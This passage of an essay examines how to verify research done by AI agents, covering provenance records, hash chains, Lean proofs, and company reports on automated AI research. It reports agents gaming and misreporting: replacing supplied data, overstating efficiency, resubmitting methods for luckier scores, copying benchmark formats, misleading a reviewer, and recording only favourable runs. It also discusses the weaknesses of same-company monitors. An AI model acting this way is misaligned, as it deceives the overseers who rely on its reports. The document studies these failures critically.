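Each system's developers tested it themselves, and both tests have features that may favour the developers' own design. Wang and colleagues compared the claims each system made, which differed in number and content, so an agent can get a low rate by making many modest claims. Human reviewers checked only 20 selected audit results and changed six, all to "supported".

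The main DiscoveryAgent test corrupted the claims but not the analysis, so the auditor only had to find the correct figure in the trace and compare it with the claim. If the analysis had been wrong, the report and the trace would have agreed. Queen and colleagues therefore warn that their scores don't measure scientific correctness. The auditor in Luo and colleagues' experiment had the harder job of judging the work itself. That probably explains part of its lower performance, though it also ran on a weaker model. A better test would have an unconnected team plant errors in the analyses of several systems.

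### What a usable record contains

A published example shows how a reader can trace one number back to its origin. It comes from K-Veritas, a tool that records a computation as it runs, and from the position paper by its developers, Keita and Homan (2026), *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*. The claim is that a small language model trained on short stories reached a validation loss of 1.1907 (a measure of its prediction error). The record connects this number to three things:

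- **The run.** The program printed the number at step 14,000 of a run that lasted 2 hours and 23 minutes. The record gives the exact command, the hardware and the random seed, and lists no other runs.
- **The code.** The tool tracked 66 files, none of which had changed by the end of the run. The saved code is public.
- **The data.** The training text came in 50 files. The public archive leaves these out, but the record includes their hashes.

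A hash is a short code calculated from the contents of a file. Changing a single character produces a different hash, so anyone with a copy of the stories can confirm that they are unchanged. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, a reader could have used hashes to discover that The AI Scientist-v2 had replaced the supplied data.

For a claim in words, the reader also needs to know which evidence supports it, and ordinary logs don't record that. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an evaluation of The AI Scientist. The system tried to make training more efficient and found a method that was more accurate but needed 23% more computation. It then presented the method as more efficient. The logs showed what the system had run, but the evaluators needed hours to work out how it had arrived at that claim.

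Rasheed and colleagues propose two measures for the links between claims and evidence:

provenance coverage = claims with a complete path back to their sources / all claims

provenance soundness = citations whose source supports the claim / all citations

In their illustration, an agent answers a question with three claims and four citations. One claim has a complete path, so coverage is 1/3. One citation supports the claim it accompanies, so soundness is 1/4. Coverage alone isn't enough, because an agent could cite a real paper for every sentence even if none of those papers supported what it wrote.

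Soundness is harder to measure, because it requires judging what a source supports. Rasheed and colleagues use a model to score how well a source supports a claim, from 0 to 1, and count the scores above a threshold (0.5 in their illustration). If this model misreads papers in the same way as the agent, the measure will be too high. They also propose measuring how many of the conflicts between sources a report mentions, and how many minutes an expert needs to verify a claim.

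All parts of a record must also refer to the same version of the claim. *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable* (Tiltack, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a person approves a claim and somebody then edits its wording. The evidence and the approval are genuine but apply to the earlier wording. Their proposed protocol would let an author publish only the exact version that had passed every check. They have tested it on software models but not yet at a journal. Some proposals for journals would also record which decisions people made and which they left to AI.

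### How a hash chain reveals tampering

A record is only useful if nobody has secretly changed it. An administrator can alter or delete an entry in an ordinary log without leaving a sign, as Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) points out in *NovaFabric*, which presents a system for recording agent runs. A hash chain makes such changes visible. The method goes back to work by Haber and Stornetta on proving when a document existed. Each entry gets a hash calculated from its own content and the hash of the entry before it:

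hash of entry *j* = H(content of entry *j*, hash of entry *j* − 1)

Suppose an agent analyses the survey of pupils and finds that an extra hour of sleep goes with two more points in mathematics. Somebody later changes the two to a five. With made-up hashes of three characters (real ones often have 64), the chain changes as follows:

| Entry | Original content | Original hash | Hash after the change to entry 2 |
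|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loaded 400 records | 7c1 | 7c1 |
| 2 | Estimated a difference of 2 points | a94 | e03 |
| 3 | Wrote the report | 51f | b68 |

Entry 3 gets a new hash even though its content is unchanged, because its hash depends on entry 2's. If the forger changes only the text, a verifier who recalculates the hashes finds that entry 2 no longer matches. If the forger also recalculates the hashes, the last one becomes b68, which doesn't match the 51f that an outside service signed at the end of the session. A verifier can detect deleted or reordered entries in the same way. The signature has to come from outside, because a forger who held the signing key could build and sign a new chain with no visible fault.

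As long as the key is safe, an intact chain proves that the entries are the ones the service sealed, in their original order, but not that the method was sound. For example, the AI Scientist-v2 could have produced an intact chain for its paper that had a 57% overlap between training and test data.

The chain also can't prove that nothing went unrecorded. An agent could run an analysis twenty times on another computer and then record only the twenty-first run. K-Veritas lists every run started with it, including those that fail, so readers can count those attempts, but it can't show runs made outside the tool. A recorder may also miss some kinds of event. In its evaluation, NovaFabric captured every expected call to a model and to tools on a common interface, but only about 65% of all the evidence the test scenarios were meant to yield. Keita and Homan address this by writing each entry before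 the action takes effect, so that the agent can't carry out an action of a listed type inside the system without leaving an entry.

A chain also can't prove that the reason an agent gave was the real one. Suppose the agent wrote in the log that it left out ten pupils because they were ill. The chain proves that the agent wrote this at that point, but the agent may have left them out because the result looked better without them. NovaFabric doesn't try to record a model's internal reasoning. An auditor can still test the explanation, for example by looking for other ill pupils whom the agent kept.

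Finally, an entry may have been false from the start. A compromised operating system can send the recorder wrong measurements, which the chain then preserves unchanged.

### From checklists to nonrepudiable results

Most AI research agents come with much less than this. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 systems and found that 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or traces needed to reproduce a run. They propose a checklist for reviewers that links each disclosure to the failure it helps to detect and sets a minimum standard of evidence. The items they looked for in the 24 systems include:

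- the code, seeds and traces;
- the rule for choosing which results to report;
- the method for checking that an idea is new;
- the points at which people intervened.

The rule for choosing results is especially useful for detecting selection after the fact, provided the trace is there to confirm it.

Keita and Homan object that existing conference checklists rely on the author's word. Someone who invented results can tick every box, and even honest authors leave things out. They cite a survey of 400 AI papers, each of which documented only 20% to 30% of the variables needed for reproduction. They want computer science conferences to require nonrepudiable results, which come with a sealed record that the author can't later alter or deny. The recorder must not change the computation or read the data, an independent service must hold the signing key, and anyone must be able to verify the record.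 To use the tool K-Veritas, an author adds a short prefix to the usual command, and the tool sends the service only a hash of the session.

Conferences would introduce the requirement in stages. They would first award a badge to papers with a sealed record, then expect every author to provide a record, and finally reject papers without one or examine them more closely. Keita and Homan think this would take three to eight years.

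They accept that determined cheats will find ways around the system, but argue that it would make fabrication harder. It now takes only a text editor, but with the system a cheat would have to run a real computation or compromise an operating system. This is less reassuring for AI-driven research, because an agent can easily run many real computations and record only a favourable one.

Another objection is that a single signing service would have too much power over which results count as science. Keita and Homan answer that several independent services should share the role, and that a paper without a record could still be accepted. That is hard to reconcile with the final stage of their plan. Keita and Homan would allow a minimal record for companies that want to protect their methods, with the final figures, times, software versions and seeds, but an auditor looking for the failures that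 Luo and colleagues studied would find little in it.

Keita and Homan support their case with examples of sealed records but don't test whether reviewers catch more errors with them. They also developed the tool they recommend, although they would accept any other that meets the same conditions. Luo and colleagues have better evidence for their recommendation to require the full trace and code with every AI-generated paper. Sealing the trace would add protection against an author who edits it before submission. But the failures in their experiment came from the agents' own choices, and an auditor can find many of these in an unedited trace, even if it isn't sealed. Logging and review take time and money, so a conference that can adopt only one measure should start by requiring the trace and code.

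## Case reports: automated discoveries in the laboratory and in mathematics

In the audit experiments, researchers planted or provoked many of the errors, so they could count how many an auditor found. With a real discovery, nobody knows beforehand whether it contains an error. Somebody with the right skills has to take enough interest to check it, and they can find only the errors visible in the released data, text or code.

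### The A-Lab's new materials

The A-Lab is a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, that makes inorganic powders. In November 2023, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that it had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 it attempted. The targets came from databases of computed crystal structures. Software suggested recipes, and robots mixed and heated the ingredients and measured how the product scattered X-rays. Other software compared the scattering pattern with the one expected for the target and classified the synthesis as a success or failure.

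Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), chemists at Princeton University and University College London, then analysed the published patterns themselves. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, they concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They found that the automated analysis of the patterns was unreliable and that the predictions had neglected disorder. The computed structures gave each element its own positions in the crystal, but in a real powder similar metals often share positions at random. They estimated that two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered compounds.

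The A-Lab's own check was not independent of the prediction it tested. Nobody had measured the new compounds, so the expected X-ray pattern had to come from the computed structure. If that structure was wrongly ordered, the software also looked for the wrong pattern. The critics didn't assume order, because they knew from experience how often the metals in such compounds mix. But they reanalysed the A-Lab's data and did not remake the powders. Their analysis can show that the data don't support a claim of novelty, but it is weaker evidence of what each powder contained.

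Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work, conceded that a person could analyse the patterns better than the software, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory can do. This is a fair defence of the robots, which did make powders without help, but it doesn't support the claim that the compounds were new. The critics' paper appeared in March 2024, a little over three months after the A-Lab claim, which was based on 17 days of laboratory work.

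### What the system could have read

Google's AI co-scientist is a group of agents that propose and rank research hypotheses. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a test with José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London. His team studied pieces of DNA that move between bacteria and can spread harmful traits such as antibiotic resistance. Their experiments had given them an explanation, not yet published, for how one family of these elements had reached so many bacterial species. The elements build their own shells but take tails from different phages (viruses that infect bacteria), and the tail determines which bacteria a particle can enter. After two days, the co-scientist ranked the same explanation first among its hypotheses.

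The experiments were a good check on the hypothesis because the team had done them without the system, so its answer couldn't have influenced them. Google also told Penadés that the system had no access to his unpublished files. But in 2023 his group had published *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature*, whose title contains a large part of the answer. The main step left was to infer that the tails could come from phages that infect other species. Penadés told *New Scientist* in 2025 that the pieces were already in print and that the system had put them together.

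The match shows that the co-scientist could combine published findings into a hypothesis that experiments supported. This is useful, but it is a smaller achievement than repeating years of research in two days. We also cannot estimate a success rate from a single match without knowing how often the system's first choice was wrong on other questions. A cleaner test would use unpublished results from several groups that had published nothing close to the answer, and would record every paper the system retrieved.

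In September 2026 a dispute arose over Anthropic's announcement, reported by Reuters, that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen says that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to *The New York Times* in "Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?". Repeating the experiments would test whether the enzymes work as described, but it can't settle where the idea came from. That would require establishing what the group told the model, when, and whether any of it reached the work that Anthropic announced. Anthropic is most likely to hold the relevant records and has an interest in the answer, so an outside auditor would need access to them.

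### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematics allows a stricter check, because a computer can test every step of a proof. The usual tool is Lean, a programming language in which a person or an AI model can write both a theorem and its proof. The check works as follows:

1. The author writes the theorem as a formal statement, using definitions from Mathlib (Lean's main library of mathematics) or new ones.
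2. The author writes the proof, mostly as short commands such as "simplify this expression" or "treat these two cases separately".
3. Lean expands the commands into a complete proof, in which each step applies one of a small set of logical rules.
4. The kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, tests every step and rejects the proof if any of them breaks the rules.

The software that expands the commands is large and may contain bugs, but the kernel will reject a faulty step whatever produced it. Users therefore have to trust only the kernel, which is small enough for experts to examine closely. Programmers have also written separate kernels in other languages, so if a bug in one lets a false proof through, another will probably reject it. A careful verifier also checks that the proof doesn't use the keyword "sorry", which lets an author skip a step, or any axioms beyond the standard ones.

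The kernel is about as independent as a check can be, and a persuasive explanation has no effect on it.

But the kernel checks only whether the proof establishes the formal statement. Suppose somebody tries to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but mistakenly defines a prime as any whole number above 1. The proof is then trivial, because 2 and *n* − 2 always add up to *n*. The kernel will correctly accept it, and so will every other kernel given the same definition. A mathematician has to read the formal statement, and each new definition it relies on, to judge whether it matches the intended theorem.

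The phrase "verified in Lean" can suggest that Lean checked more than it did. *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) is about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Lean has checked every implication in the paper without gaps, but the verified theorems concern only sequences of numbers and functions of time. Assumptions taken from the literature connect these theorems to the equations, as the paper acknowledges, and Lean did not check that those assumptions hold for a fluid.

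### The Navier–Stokes claim

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the most famous problems about the Navier–Stokes equations. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which would mean that the equations break down. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for an answer. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model found a proof that this can happen, 88 hours after the effort began. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours writing the proof in Lean and verifying it.

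Outside mathematicians have broadly accepted the result. Two weeks after the announcement, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that they believed the proof to be technically correct but could learn little from its 166 pages. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought the proof might advance the field after serious rewriting.

However, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the proof that Lean checked with the pages that people read and found that they differ. They first show how this can happen with a small example. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of this fact, which factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. The model returned a valid proof with the correct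 factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted it, but the original proof was still wrong.

In OpenAI's paper, one lemma bounds the size of a solution and its first *m* derivatives in terms of the function the solution was calculated from. The written version needs bounds on *m* + 4 derivatives of that function, while the closest Lean version needs *m* + 5, because the two proofs sum different series. The terms shrink with the third power of the frequency in the written proof and with the fourth power in the Lean proof, which requires an extra derivative. Another bound, on the effect of pressure, has a different form and a substantially different proof in Lean.

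Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. The Lean proof proves the final theorem without using the stronger lemma. But mathematicians often reuse lemmas from one another's papers, and anyone who uses this one with *m* + 4 derivatives is relying on text that no machine has checked. This is a good reason to send the written proof through ordinary peer review.

They also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This rules out a program that translates every text faithfully, but people and programs can still compare a particular lemma with its translation. GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI had used for the translation, could evidently detect a fault in it when given a narrow enough question. It found the missing derivative in under four minutes when the researchers asked it to look for discrepancies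 in that lemma.

A different objection concerns the choice of problem. The Clay Institute's official wording has four versions, and the proof covers the two that allow an external force on the fluid. In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Howlett reports that most experts care about the case without such a force. The proof depends on a force constructed to make the fluid break down. On 17 September, nine days after the announcement, three mathematicians posted a proof that the method can't work without one. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago considers the Clay problem settled but the main problem still open. A kernel could not detect any of this, since the formal statement may match the official wording exactly and still leave out what specialists wanted to know.

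The origin of the proof is also in dispute. OpenAI started work after hearing a rumour, which it later connected with Levent Alpöge, an employee of Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. The two had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw this work before it was released, and that the proofs differ significantly. It concedes that it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but thinks this unlikely. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) presents the issue as whether researchers can safely use these companies' tools for unpublished work.

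As with the enzymes, checking the result doesn't show where its ideas came from. Their origin doesn't affect whether a proof is valid, but it matters for credit and for any conclusion about what the agents can do without help. OpenAI has published the agents' running time and the number of messages they sent, but an outsider would need the messages themselves and some account of the training data to trace an idea to its source.

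### Hundreds of proofs at once

A smaller release in August 2026 had already shown one limit of machine-checked proofs. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that a version of Astra found ten results using about $2,000 worth of computation, people and the model wrote them up, and the model formalised each one in Lean. Experts then spent several days reading the nearly 250-page paper. According to Scientific American, they found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent literature without citing them properly. Lean can't determine whether an idea is new or who deserves credit for it.

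On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* mentions Lean versions of "many" of the proofs without giving a number. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, went through the release four days later and give these figures:

| Item | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems the model attempted | About 4,000 |
| Problems with published results | 372 |
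| Claimed as fully solved | 63% |
| Claimed as solved in special cases | 27% |
| Accompanied by a complete Lean proof | 42% |
| Proofs published with the prompts and a summary of the attempts | 10 |
| Proofs withdrawn | 3 |
| Proofs repaired | 14 |

More than 200 of the 372 problems had no complete machine-checked proof. For the rest, Leech and colleagues note that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

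The best-checked major result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the important zeros have real part 1/2. The new paper claims that no zero has a real part above 7/8, which is much weaker than the hypothesis but much stronger than anything mathematicians had proved. Somebody outside OpenAI has repeated the Lean check. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's existing definition of the function, so a specialist can quickly compare it with the claim. People still need to read the 199-page written proof, for the same reason they need to read the Navier–Stokes paper.

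Hilbert's tenth problem for rational numbers asks whether an algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, if there is a solution in fractions. The manuscript concludes that no such algorithm exists, but its 62-page proof relies on two other new results from the same release, neither of which anyone had confirmed. If each of the three papers had an independent 90% chance of being correct, the whole argument would have a 73% chance (0.9³). Checking only the 62 pages would leave most of the risk of error unexamined.

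The first withdrawals followed this pattern. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October over one sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two had taken from it. OpenAI says an internal audit found the error, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, which also relays an OpenAI representative's estimate that about half of the results were released without full verification. To its credit, OpenAI withdrew the papers within a day and recorded the changes publicly. But it might have done such an audit before publication, when no outside mathematician had yet spent time on the faulty papers.

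News reports conflict on how far the released results had been confirmed outside OpenAI. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says an advisory group of mathematicians confirmed them, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group has not endorsed them. OpenAI's announcement supports the second account, since it mentions the group only as advising on how to release results. Later in October, Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* still described the papers as subject to independent scrutiny.

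Failed attempts on other problems can weaken the case for an unchecked proof, but not for one that the kernel has accepted, provided the formal statement is right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model really solves 300 of the 4,000 problems and produces a convincing but false proof for 2% of the other 3,700. It then returns 300 sound proofs and 74 false ones, so about one in five is wrong. A formal check can expose the false proofs, whereas exposing false positives in a statistical study would require new data.

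OpenAI also claims that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland told *Scientific American* that people should treat this as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results. The kernel can't verify this claim because it checks only the finished proof, not how many prompts, agents or people contributed to it. The average result used the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro, while a major proof can take specialists months or years to review.

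### Why cases don't give an error rate

Each of these cases shows how a check can fail. For example, the A-Lab's software looked for a pattern based on the prediction it was meant to test. Other robotic laboratories can look for the same fault in their own systems. One well-documented case is enough to show that such a failure is possible and how it happens.

We can't estimate from these cases how common the failure is. Experts examined these claims because they were famous or surprising, and in some cases a rival had a reason to object. A routine result from a less prominent laboratory may contain the same error without anyone looking for it. Critics rejected every discovery the A-Lab claimed, but that doesn't suggest that other automated laboratories do as badly.

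The count of three withdrawals has the same weakness. Three of 722 manuscripts is 0.4%, but that includes only those in which somebody had found a fatal error and OpenAI had acted on it within a day. Almost nobody had read most of the others by then. The share could rise as mathematicians work through them, and it would rise fastest in the subjects with the most experts willing to read them, whether or not those papers were worse.

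A random sample would give a better estimate. Mathematicians could pick 50 results at random from those without complete Lean proofs, assign each to specialists with no connection to OpenAI, and record every fatal error. If they found none, they could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 6%, assuming the specialists would have caught any error. The same reviewers could read the formal statements for a second sample, drawn from the results with Lean proofs, to find out how often the kernel had checked a different theorem from the one claimed.

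## Company reports: who checks AI research done by AI?

Outside mathematicians can read the proofs that OpenAI publishes and rerun the Lean files. Outside researchers can check much less when an AI company uses its models to study or improve its own models, because the company holds most of the records. The company also benefits if the results look good.

The checks inside the company may also be weak. Suppose Claude trains a smaller model to stop deceiving users, then grades that model's answers. If Claude doesn't recognise a certain kind of evasive answer as deceptive, it won't train the model to avoid such answers and won't mark them down, so the training will seem to have worked. A second copy of Claude would probably miss the same answers, since models from one company tend to share errors.

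### Claude as an alignment researcher

In August 2026, Anthropic released a study of AI research agents that try to correct alignment failures, which are ways in which a model behaves against the intentions of its developers or users. It first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later version, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, drops "reliably" from the title and limits the claim to failures that researchers already know how to measure. The study covers ten of them:

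| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain a needless advantage |
| Deception | States a falsehood under pressure although it has the right answer |
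| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on small open-weight models from other developers. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent searched the literature, wrote a short paper describing a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score from a separate program. The system froze the paper before the agent saw any results, a step similar to preregistration.

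The score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the training closed:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that improves from 60% to 80% has closed half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed across three to five benchmarks. This mean falls to zero if the model fails to improve on any one of them. The evaluator also rejected methods that clearly reduced the model's ability in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

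Chen and colleagues then tested the methods on cases the agents had not seen:

- **A hidden benchmark.** The agents didn't know it existed, and the operating system kept its data out of their reach. For all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model.
- **Simulated conversations.** A tool called Petri tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns. The trained models did better on almost every failure and length of conversation.
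- **Larger models.** The gains persisted in models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

The team used the hidden benchmark to choose which leading methods to run on the other two tests. It acknowledges that the benchmark was therefore no longer a clean test of the chosen methods, and relies on Petri for a clean test.

Claude also did much of the checking. One copy of Opus 4.8 read the code for each method before it ran, and another reviewed any run that a monitor had flagged for cheating. They confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In others, it had copied the format of a benchmark into the training data or tried to mislead the reviewer. None of these attempts produced a method that the study reports.

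But 2.4% is only the rate of cheating that Claude found in Claude's work. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of it, because the model's bad intentions still tend to appear in its written reasoning. Planting known cheats in some of the records would show how many the monitor misses.

The code and benchmarks are public, so another laboratory can repeat the main experiments without Anthropic's help. It would need that help to repeat a further experiment, in which Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The researcher, the subject and the standard of comparison all came from Anthropic. Anthropic's summary describes the solution as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than the company's production procedure, but a reader can't check this ratio without details of that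 procedure.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

As a human baseline, the team collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and each person had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of them, no human idea that passed the capability check scored above zero.

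Anthropic's summary reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while people closed 20%. The agents' figure comes from their best methods, but the human figure is an average over six researchers. The summary gives the agents' lead over the best human proposal as 20%.

The people also had only one attempt and couldn't revise their idea after seeing a score, whereas the agents tried about 150 methods per failure. The best of many noisy scores is usually too high. If 150 equally good methods each had a random error with a standard deviation of three percentage points, the top score would overstate the true result by about eight points on average.

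Chen and colleagues point out both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They add that researchers at leading AI companies might do better with more time, resources and incentives. They conclude that agents can search on a large scale for promising methods, which people can then refine. A fairer comparison would give both sides the same number of attempts and retest the winners on new evaluations.

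In another experiment, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. Both groups had read the same human literature, so this doesn't show that human ideas are useless. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods built on one published technique. In a single trial without the literature review, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%.

### Two unpublished questions

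The agents in Anthropic's study could use benchmarks to measure whether they were improving. In open-ended research, someone first has to decide what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on this kind of research, using questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers weren't yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The original authors graded the agents' papers.

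One question was whether developers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a model for tabular data loses accuracy on new data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model and additional computing time.

The agents ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly all the technical problems themselves. But the original authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. In the detector study, the agent tried a few signals, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal existed. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

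An AI reviewer inside the system had raised many of the experts' objections and never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the experiments. A check like this has little effect if the agent can proceed whatever the verdict. The reviewer's accuracy is also unknown, as Kirgis and colleagues note, because a reviewer that rejected everything would have given the same verdicts.

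Two cases can show that a well-funded agent may complete the engineering and still fail at the research, but not how often this happens. An agent that succeeded on half of such questions would fail two in a row a quarter of the time, and at the usual 95% confidence level, two failures rule out only success rates above about 78%. When the team repeated the detector study with GPT-5.6 Sol, it found similar weaknesses. This makes it less likely that a fault specific to Claude or its software explains the result, but the sample is still only two questions.

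The graders were not neutral either. They knew that an AI system had written the papers, had already answered the questions their own way, and were co-authors of the study. The paper discloses that some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The team released the reviews so that others can judge them. In a stronger test, specialists would grade a mix of human and AI papers on the same question without knowing which were which.

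The results are compatible with Anthropic's. The same model did well when it received a score after every attempt and badly when it had to judge whether its own work was good enough.

### How companies measure their own automation

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. That is a good reason to let outsiders examine the evidence, which they may find weaker than the company does.

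METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, METR criticised the size and framing of a staff survey. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it fully. METR kept this objection in an updated review that took into account the changes it expected Anthropic to make.

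In September, Anthropic introduced an index of how far Claude automates its research. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, the AI system does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% at AL3 or above. It found none at AL5.

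Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records, and says in its post that its models made the ratings. Distinguishing AL3 from AL4 takes judgment, so a small bias could change the result considerably. If 90% of the work were at AL3 or AL4, and the model wrongly rated one in ten AL3 tasks as AL4, a true AL4 share of 19% would appear as 26%. Bias of this kind is a less likely explanation for the increase since February, provided that Anthropic used the same method and similar records for both months.

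The same announcement shows that people review little of the agents' work. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. One automated system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person. This monitoring is meant to detect dangerous behaviour, so even the human review of those 50 transcripts doesn't check whether the research is correct.

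OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher a few days. The definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed or how much help it may receive. OpenAI reports that over half of the successful tasks in the 4–8 hour range needed at least one human intervention, and these tasks are shorter than the multi-day tasks in the definition.

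An AI classifier decided whether the agents had succeeded, and OpenAI left out cases with an uncertain outcome. If, for example, 40 of 100 tasks succeeded, 20 failed and 40 were uncertain, the reported success rate would be 67%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 80%.

OpenAI also found that its research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for each workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. A day that an agent spends on a failed experiment also counts towards the total. OpenAI accepts that such figures are hard to interpret, and thinks companies should have to track their progress publicly.

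An outside evaluator would need a complete list of the company's tasks, including abandoned ones, and would have to draw a random sample itself. About 300 tasks would be enough to estimate a share of 26% to within five percentage points. The evaluator would also need definitions of "leads" and "succeeds" that were written before the sample was drawn. People and a model from another company could then rate the same tasks separately, and the evaluator could report how often they disagreed. Even perfect ratings would measure automation, not how much faster research becomes. To measure speed, a company would have to randomly assign comparable tasks to teams with and without agents, and check later which results held up.

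### Who pays the checker, and who publishes

An outside evaluator needs access to the company's records to do this, and its findings help the public only if someone publishes them. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to hosting outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this, according to the news agency ANI. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to take evaluators from several organisations and give them access to its processes, systems and data comparable to its own staff's. That access would let them draw their own sample of tasks and read the traces.

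The pledges, as reported, leave open who will pay the evaluators, whether they may publish without the company's consent, and whether OpenAI's evaluators would see as much as Anthropic's. An evaluator with full access but no right to publish can warn the company but not its critics or regulators.

Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers an external auditor, internal controls and a board committee. But it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Its reported terms don't settle who pays the auditor, which records the auditor may see or who may publish the findings.

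Illinois has much more definite rules. Its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Large developers of the most advanced models must have an independent audit every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later.

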